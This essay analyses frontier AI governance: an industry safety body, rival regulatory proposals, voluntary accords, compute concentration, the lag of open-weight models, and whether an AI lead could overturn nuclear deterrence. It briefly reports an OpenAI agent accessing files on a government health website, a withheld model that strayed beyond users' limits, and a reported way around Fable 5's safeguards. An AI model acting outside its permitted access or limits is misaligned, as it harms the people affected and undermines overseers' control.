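Foreign ownership could also make a race less attractive. Suppose a country values its own controlled victory at 100 and a rival's at 40, so it gains 60 by winning. If it owned enough of the rival's companies to value the rival's victory at 60, it would gain only 40 by winning. This incentive works only if investors trust the host government to respect their property. A government with a decisive advantage could confiscate foreign shares, and investors would have the least protection when their shares became most valuable.

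### The industry's own regulator

SAFA is closer to being set up than any of the international designs. The companies aim to launch it in late 2026 or early 2027. Infobae's *Google, OpenAI y Anthropic crean un organismo para vigilar la seguridad* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that Hassabis published in July. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. The later Infobae report describes SAFA as a reduced version of the CERN plan, but SAFA would not merge any companies, and its proposed work is more like inspection.

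According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, define what the companies' voluntary promises require, and set qualifications for auditors. The planners disagree about whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some want it to do so because they think the government's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has too few resources.

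FINRA has legal backing that SAFA lacks. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. A broker that FINRA expels loses much of its business, but an AI company that left SAFA could keep training models unless customers or investors cared enough to punish it.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an order for a public-private body but shelved it after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, publicly objected, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Officials then told the three companies to reach an industry consensus first.

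Meta and Nvidia argue that SAFA would protect the three largest developers from smaller competitors. Both have an obvious interest, since Meta competes with the founders and Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone, but the risk they describe is real. If testing costs every developer $50 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion and 10 per cent from one that earns $500 million. The founders could also write technical standards that suit their own systems. Meta and most open-weight developers would be outside the first round of assessments, but SAFA could later decide that their models had become capable enough to include.

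David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, has made a similar accusation against Amodei's legislative proposals, saying that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers. Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to slow down the leading companies while giving smaller ones an advantage, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder reports that the framework Anthropic published in June, for example, would apply only to developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations and also meet a size test.

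Exemptions address the complaint about cost better than the complaint about danger, because a small company might build a dangerous model by copying a larger one. American companies also cannot make the Chinese company Moonshot AI follow standards they have written for each other. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* (Shepard and Eastland) describes Moonshot's open-weight model, Kimi K3, as a rival to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

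ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg wants each company to take responsibility for the safety of its own products. That would avoid a cartel, but it would give outsiders no way to stop a company that misjudges a risk. An independent regulator with open membership and public standards would address more of both sides' concerns than the planned SAFA, though it would need the government backing that Zuckerberg and Huang opposed.

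### The two proposals of 30 November

Two rival plans for setting limits appeared within hours of each other on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for a law giving the US government power over the pace of development. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then published an essay in which they asked AI companies to agree among themselves on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed humans.

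OpenAI proposes a series of capability thresholds. Before passing each one, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The first test would focus on whether people could still monitor what the company's models were doing. Altman and Brockman say that the September pause in training hurt OpenAI's competitive position, and that OpenAI did not know whether other companies were following comparable standards.

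To measure capability, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If a passage has $N$ words or word fragments, and the model gives the correct one at position $i$ a probability of $p_i$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gave the correct word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. Better predictions lower the number. Perplexity is useful for tracking models trained in similar ways, but it depends on which text the developer chooses and how the model divides it into fragments.

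Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its models much better at research without crossing a threshold. OpenAI has promised to publish its figures, but they come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check. The essay doesn't say who would verify the limits, where the first one should be, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

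Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes Amodei's plan for regulating frontier models. Companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit the models, and officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable or the safeguards were inadequate. Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. In June Amodei had called for a power to block the release of dangerous models, so extending it to training was a substantial change.

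He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if officials extend the wait, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The rule would set a legal minimum on the time between generations, which Ord identifies as crucial to whether progress can run away. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which would allow up to 26.

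The wait would give researchers time to study a new model before relying on its work, but it wouldn't limit how much each generation could improve. The previous model could also keep doing research during the wait. A regulator would have to decide when an improvement was large enough to count, or companies might avoid the rule by making many small ones. The rule also wouldn't slow a developer in another country.

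Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Amodei calls this a very substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that a company can slow down without a law, at least briefly, but also that even a short delay can seem like a large sacrifice to the company.

A legal power to stop training matters only if the agency can use it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The institute suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. Amodei's proposal would give officials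 the power that CAISI lacks in this framework, but they would still need enough staff to understand a model before its maker wanted to use it.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the audits and reports would have enough force. Companies could meet a reporting requirement without being candid. He says that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with a Californian law and kept a separate one for its real policy. He also thinks that companies have given embedded evaluators less access than they promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. These are reasons to let evaluators report directly to an agency and to penalise companies that obstruct them.

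Other critics think slowing down is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Amodei believes a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. That argument applies most strongly to a pause by one country and has little bearing on a ban that all the leading countries joined and could verify. Such a ban would depend heavily on inspection.

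The two plans could work together. Amodei welcomes OpenAI's perplexity measure as a step towards a common way to track capability, and a law could use agreed measures to decide when its rules apply. But a law that relied mainly on perplexity would miss the same improvements in reasoning that OpenAI's thresholds miss.

### What governments and companies have agreed

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that they promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force. For now the accord is voluntary, and neither the government nor an auditor can use it to stop a training run.

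Amodei supports the accord but argues that one company could endanger the public by abandoning its promises, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). If five companies each had a 90 per cent chance of keeping a promise, independently of the others, the chance that all five would keep it would be 59 per cent. In practice the chances are linked, because a company that sees a competitor break a promise is more likely to break its own.

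The administration also created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its charter focuses on procedures for reporting breaches, hacks and models that act outside their instructions. The Force has ruled out seeking new legislation, Infobae reports, so any law like the one Amodei proposed would have to come from Congress. In the Business Times's view, such a law became more likely after large Democratic victories in the November midterm elections.

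The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The channel could prevent one side from mistaking an escaped system for a deliberate attack, but it gives neither side a right to inspect the other's laboratories. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while tightening controls on its access to chips. China might find it hard to accept limits from a country that is also trying to keep it behind. An American offer of equal treatment would be more credible if the United States eased the chip controls as inspections proved reliable.

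Newer initiatives outside the United States are also mostly voluntary. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft endorsed the ten Dumfries House Principles on 4 December. The Ditchley Foundation drafted the principles after a meeting with King Charles III. They give developers and the organisations that use their models a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation. Britain separately plans to use its G20 presidency to build a coalition of countries willing to regulate AI, and the UN General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December.

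Australia is planning binding rules for frontier AI companies. On 10 November its government announced a new regulator that could impose significant penalties on those operating in the country. The announcement came after an OpenAI agent gained access to files on a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) says the companies would have to allow independent evaluations, report incidents rapidly and maintain security controls during development, although the government has not yet published a draft law or said which models it would cover. Australia could make compliance a condition of doing business there, but a company willing to give up the Australian market could still train any model it wanted in California or Beijing.

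## Would progress stay with a few rich developers?

If only a few developers can build the most capable models, a regulator would have fewer to watch and fewer could hope to dominate. People who expect dominance assume that the number stays very small, while people who expect diffusion think others would soon follow. Researchers can partly test these views by measuring who has the chips, what a top model costs to train, and how long it takes before anyone can download one as good. The results so far give some support to each view. A few American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity (compute), but Chinese developers with a small fraction of it have released models about as good as the best American ones of several months earlier.

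### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It counts chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, based on their peak speed. A chip rated at 2.3 times the H100's speed counts as 2.3 H100s, although its real advantage depends on the work it does. Google alone had the equivalent of about five million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

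The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train models on them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, and Epoch AI counts rented chips as the property of the company that rents them out. Google and Meta have their own AI laboratories, but they also use chips to choose advertisements and recommend videos, and Google rents many to outside customers. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the estimate is that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) later gave a figure for each of them at the end of 2025:

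| Developer | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

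Epoch estimates that 16 million H100 equivalents were running if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, and the five used 38 per cent of that total. If chips take six months, about 12 million were running and the five used about half. The rest goes to smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and other kinds of AI such as video generation and robotics.

A new competitor with enough money could therefore still rent a lot of compute, but this may not last. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 per cent of the world's compute, and theirs keeps quadrupling each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. Competition for chips has already raised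 the hourly price of renting them by about 30 per cent in 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2.

The owners of compute also have power over the developers who rent it. In the outcome that Sam Altman called terrible, one developer cuts off its rivals' access to chips. OpenAI could not do this today because it rents its compute. Google is better placed to do it because its rival Anthropic rents compute from it, though Google would lose a large customer.

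### How compute divides between countries

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Their share had fallen over time and was smaller than that of any leading American cloud company. They owned about one million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold, so OpenAI alone probably used more compute than all Chinese companies owned.

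American export controls limit which chips Nvidia and AMD may sell in China. The companies responded by designing versions for the Chinese market, such as Nvidia's H800 and H20. When the United States tightened its controls on the H20, Nvidia's official exports to China paused, and the Chinese company Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. By April 2026, Nvidia was preparing to sell China the more advanced H200.

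The 5 per cent leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch cites an estimate, with a wide margin of error, that more than 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. A hundred thousand H100s would matter a great deal to a single Chinese developer but would raise the national total by only about a tenth. Compute rented abroad could matter more, but Epoch's ownership figures don't measure it.

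If compute alone determined capability, the export controls would already have settled which country leads, and by a wide margin.

### What it costs to compete

Frontier developers seldom disclose what a training run costs. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in rented compute to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later.

The final training run is only part of a leading developer's spending. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on compute in 2025, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. Roughly half of its compute in 2025 went to research and training, and the rest to serving customers. In 2024, most of its research and training compute went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. A follower that learns the results of such experiments can avoid much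 of this cost.

This spending depends on revenue growing very quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. Worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of the world's output. Once the leading developers use most of the available compute, they can keep quadrupling their compute only if total investment more than doubles every year. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise the leaders' spending would have to grow more slowly, and rivals could keep up more easily.

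### Cheaper for everyone, including the leader

A given level of AI performance gets cheaper every year, which seems to favour followers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why it need not. Let $i$ be the money a developer spends on training compute. The function $f_h$ converts money into computing operations, and $f_a$ converts operations into performance $p$:

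$$p = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

Better chips improve $f_h$ and better algorithms improve $f_a$. Together, these improvements make an existing level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. In what they call the performance effect, the same budget also buys better performance, so the developer with the largest budget can reach a level nobody has reached. A capability can therefore spread to more people while the richest developer stays ahead.

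Suppose that a developer spends $1 billion to train a model, and that the cost of matching it falls by a factor of $g$ each year. The time until a rival can match it for $10 million is

$$t = \frac{\ln(1{,}000{,}000{,}000/10{,}000{,}000)}{\ln g} = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln g}$$

With threefold yearly gains, this takes about 4.2 years, and with sixfold gains about 2.6. Past gains were close to the lower rate. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or nearly fourfold a year. Two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, a gain of a little over threefold a year. Sixfold gains might be realistic if AI systems did much of the research.

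While the rival waits 4.2 years, the original developer can spend another $1 billion, which by then buys a run that would have cost $100 billion at the old prices. If neither budget changes and both developers have the same methods, the rival remains 4.2 years behind. Faster progress shortens this delay but does not eliminate it.

The delay grows if only the leader increases its spending. Pilz and colleagues report that the largest developers have doubled their spending on training compute about every two years. At that rate, if efficiency triples every year, a rival whose budget stays at $10 million falls nearly three months further behind each year.

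Pilz and colleagues describe several conditions that change this result. A follower can catch up if further improvement is no longer useful. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget gains little there. It can gain much more in financial trading or a lawsuit, where the aim is to beat an opponent and the side with a slightly better model may take most of the winnings. A leader might also keep its customers after losing its technical lead, because its model is already part of the software they use.

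The assumption that everyone has the same methods has become less realistic. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. If leaders use their best models to find better algorithms and keep the results secret, only they get the improvement in $f_a$. A developer that publishes a model's trained parameters, however, immediately gives everyone the benefit of its spending, and theft of the parameters can also spread that benefit.

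### How far behind are open-weight models?

People outside the leading companies can use open-weight models without anyone's continuing permission. Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, to measure how far these models lag behind the best ones. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which no model had been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six under a stricter test that requires the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score. Epoch's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

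These figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. Developers can prepare their models for tests whose questions are public, and Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, uses nine public and eight mostly private benchmarks to measure how long open-weight models take to match a score after a closed model first passes it. The delay is four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. It was shortest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since.

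The private tests may in turn exaggerate the delay. To keep their questions secret, evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. OpenAI has also had access to some FrontierMath problems, which could have helped its models pass a threshold early. Even so, CAISI, the American government's testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Four months is probably too low an estimate for work that no public test covers.

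Cyber capability matters more for a dispute about dangerous systems. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 separate security tasks and a set of simulated networks to attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well on the separate tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. On a simulated network that requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, though it treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such tests.

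It is unclear whether the delay is shrinking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that the general delay had shrunk over two years, to between four and eight months. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a cyber delay of six to seven months in October 2026 for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Since the evaluators use different tests, a difference of a month or two between their estimates means little.

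All these methods also measure the delay only in hindsight. They identify an old closed model that today's open-weight model can match, but not when an open-weight model will match today's best closed one. If a closed developer makes a sudden advance, the measured delay stays the same at first and grows only as months pass without a match. Some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has seen came in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

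Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how much the answer depends on the task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding (building the parts of a program that users see). It also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on general text while costing 40 per cent less. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks, which included turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks.

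### Why followers are closer than their budgets suggest

These delays are much shorter than one would expect from the gap in spending. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ computing operations and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with $6.6 \times 10^{25}$, about eleven times as many. GPT-5 scored 150 on the Capabilities Index and Kimi K2.5 scored 148, a difference well within the margin of error. If efficiency improved threefold a year, closing an elevenfold gap in compute would take 2.2 years, but Moonshot released its model less than six months after OpenAI did. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147, though it may have used 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5.

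Epoch labels its compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, so the true gaps could be smaller. The comparison also leaves out other benefits OpenAI may have gained from its compute, such as abilities the tests miss. But even with a threefold error, Moonshot would still have progressed faster than cheaper training alone can explain. So followers must also be benefiting from the leaders, through leaks or distillation.

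The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's uneven results. A follower can buy as many coding answers from a leading model as it can afford, but the leading companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks. The follower would then have less to copy in the areas where governments most want the leader to stay ahead. Kimi K3's scores fit this explanation, but they would also fit a decision by Moonshot to concentrate on coding because customers pay for it.

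If followers depend on copying, export controls slow them less than the controls' effect on chip ownership suggests, because a country with few chips can still get the results of experiments run elsewhere.

### When a few months behind is good enough

A user who needs a particular job done may not care which developer is ahead. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a piece for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. They think this is new. DeepSeek's R1 attracted more attention in January 2025, but they believe nobody used it for economically valuable work.

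Models behind the frontier are also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The gap was larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at $0.28. If enough customers decide that a model six months behind is good enough, the leading developers will have less revenue to spend on developing their next models. Competition could then reduce their lead even if no other developer caught up.

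Attackers can use a cheaper model too. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A better closed model existed, but that did not protect users still waiting for the update.

Some models that anyone may download are too large for most individuals to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 80-gigabyte H100s. A company or a university could rent that many, but very few individuals would. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year, so an individual may have to wait several months longer than a company for similar performance.

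Open-weight developers are also a small group. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites the investment firm a16z's estimate that about 80 per cent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. If the Chinese government or a few Chinese companies decided to end the publication of parameters, those start-ups would be left with the models they had already downloaded. Alibaba already offers some of its models, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through its own servers.

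### Restricted releases in 2026

Several developers limited access to their most capable models in 2026. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected users. OpenAI withheld the strongest cyber features of GPT-6 Astra from ordinary customers, and Google restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon. A company can also sell the same model in two versions. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one underlying model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and Mythos 5 to a smaller group with some of them removed. Comparing an open-weight model with Fable 5 would therefore miss some of what Mythos 5's users can do.

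The government order that led Anthropic to withdraw both models in June was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that officials gave only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported on 30 June that the Commerce Department had ended the restrictions after a review.

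If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the order denied the public a product more than a capability. But it shows that a government can withdraw a closed model from everyone within hours. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary cyber reviews apply to certain closed models but, so far, not to open ones. Governments can therefore restrict frontier models most easily. If they restrict only those, the gap between the closed and open-weight models available to the public will shrink, while the leading companies' internal models may keep improving.

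### The models that outsiders cannot test

Let $D$ be the delay between the best publicly available model and an open-weight model that matches it. Let $H$ be how long a leading developer has a model of a given capability before the public can use one as good. The full delay between the developer's internal model and the open-weight one is

$$D + H$$

Using Epoch's figure of four months for $D$ and an illustrative three months for $H$, open-weight models are seven months behind internal models. Using the eight to ten months from private tests for $D$ instead, they are eleven to thirteen months behind. If capability doubles every four months, an internal model is about 3.4 times as capable as an open-weight model seven months behind it, and twice as capable as one four months behind.

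Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate leaves out models that companies withhold for safety or commercial reasons. Little public evidence shows how long they withhold them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after it said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. If the withheld model was better than anything on sale, OpenAI's staff had that advantage for at least that long. But the model had trouble staying within users' limits, which may have made it less useful for research than its abilities suggest.

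Followers also have internal models. If Moonshot or Alibaba waits $H'$ months before releasing a model, the delay between the leader's best system and its own is $D + H - H'$. When both the leader and the follower wait three months, the public delay of four months is also the true delay between them, but most people would still be seven months behind the leader. A few rich developers could stay close to each other while everyone else fell further behind. Neither the dominance view nor the diffusion view describes this outcome well.

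$H$ matters most if an intelligence explosion begins and the leader is using its best model to help build the next one, because competitors cannot distil a model they have no access to. Secrecy could then increase both $H$ and $D$. The waiting period that Amodei proposed would reduce the advantage of secrecy, because a developer cannot pull ahead with a model it isn't using.

Developers could settle much of this question by recording, for each level of capability, the date an internal model first reached it on a private test and the date the public could first use an equally capable model. They could report these dates confidentially to CAISI or AISI, along with the generation times that Ord wants governments to collect. The same evaluators would have to test the internal models, the best open-weight models and the models that Chinese companies offer only through their servers, under the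 same conditions. Estimates of $H$ from press releases will always be poor, because companies choose what to announce.

If open-weight models still lag by AISI's figure of four to seven months, one should match Mythos Preview's cyber results between August and November 2026. Outsiders can check this without any company's help. In July, Kimi K3 was well short of the newest cyber models. A much longer wait would suggest that the spring's advance was harder to copy than earlier ones.

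Restricted releases can help test how much followers depend on copying. If the delay grows for abilities that leaders withhold but stays the same for coding, which they sell to everyone, distillation probably explains much of how followers catch up. If the delay stays the same for both, followers are making more of the progress themselves. The strongest evidence that progress would stay with a few developers would be if $H$ grew as AI systems took over more of the research, even if the public delay stayed at four months.

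## Would a lead in AI become military dominance?

If one country's developers kept a lead of several months and its government put their best models to military use, some of its rivals would still have nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "subnuclear dominance" for the power to subdue adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence. A state with what the paper calls a "strategic monopoly" could also escape nuclear retaliation. Bostrom's complete world domination requires a strategic monopoly, because a state that can destroy an attacker's cities does not have to obey the attacker.

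### What nuclear weapons changed

James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to undo this protection, in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published with RAND. Armies once had to defeat other armies before they could inflict the worst harm on the population behind them. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a state like that would have needed a powerful ally to deter an invasion by a major power, but with nuclear weapons North Korea can do so alone. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea give up its own.

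Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the stakes. So even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

This argument applies only to states that have nuclear weapons or a reliable ally with them. More than 180 countries have no nuclear weapons of their own. Fearon accepts that AI could help an army take territory from a non-nuclear opponent, or marginal territory from a nuclear one. A leader in AI might therefore dominate much of the world without achieving a strategic monopoly.

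To go further, it would have to defeat mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither side attacks because each could destroy the other in reply. According to Pimpale, this condition assumes that the victim's leaders are able and willing to retaliate, that enough of their weapons survive, and that retaliation does harm that the attacker cares about. An attacker needs to overturn only one of these assumptions. A dictator who cared little for his own citizens would need a smaller technological lead than a democracy, because he would accept more damage. The technical routes, according to Rodriguez, are finding the weapons, disabling the networks that command them, and defending against missiles.

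### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an attacker today does not know where all of its enemy's submarines and launchers are, and its missiles are not fast or precise enough to destroy every silo before the enemy can launch. Pimpale suggests in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-assisted research could improve detection and make missiles more accurate. Hendrycks and colleagues call the extreme case, in which submarines could no longer hide, a "transparent ocean".

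An attacker would also need a vast number of sensors, enough weapons for every target, and the ability to strike them all at almost the same time. Detection may only narrow a submarine's position to a stretch of sea, so the attacker might have to use several warheads to be confident of destroying it. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that takes the prospect of AI dominance seriously, this would be especially hard for China, which has about 600 warheads.

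Fearon puts more weight on the fact that nobody can rehearse such an attack. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to work together the first time. AI could improve the simulations, but they would still rest on guesses about what the enemy had hidden. A leader would have no good way to check a forecast of 99 per cent success.

The defender can also make the attacker's task harder by adding decoys, spreading its forces out or moving them somewhere safer. Even if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, beyond the reach of enemy anti-submarine forces.

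Edward Geist, a nuclear security specialist at RAND, goes further. According to Fearon's summary of his work, combining the sensor data for a perfect first strike may be computationally intractable, in which case greater intelligence would not help. The argument is weaker if the attacker is willing to lose a city, because an approximate solution might then be good enough.

### Stopping the missiles that survive

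An attacker that cannot destroy every weapon might try to intercept the rest. Suppose that the defence stops each incoming warhead independently with probability $p$. The chance that none of $n$ warheads arrives is

$$P_0 = p^n$$

Against 200 warheads, the results are:

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Warheads expected to arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.00004 |
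| 0.99 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

If 200 warheads were each aimed at a different city, a country whose defences stopped even 99 per cent of them would still expect to lose two cities. To have a 99 per cent chance of losing none, it would need defences that let through only about one warhead in 20,000.

The attacker's chances improve if it strikes first. If it destroys 180 of the 200 warheads on the ground, and its defence stops each of the other 20 with probability 0.99, the chance that none arrives rises from 0.13 to 0.82. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes combining a first strike with missile defence as more plausible than relying on either alone. But the attacker would be starting a war with nearly a one-in-five chance of losing at least one city.

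Failures are also unlikely to be independent. A decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the others, and one software fault could disable the whole system. An attacker whose defence had a 5 per cent chance of failing completely would face the same chance of all 20 surviving warheads arriving, however good the defence was otherwise.

Missile defence needs a lot of hardware too. Missiles are easiest to hit while their engines are burning, but a defender that does not know where they will be launched has to station interceptors above the whole planet. By the essay's estimate, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18. If the number rose in proportion, destroying ten launched together from one area would require 16,000. AI might make interceptors much cheaper, but unless only the defender benefited, it would make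 missiles and decoys cheaper as well.

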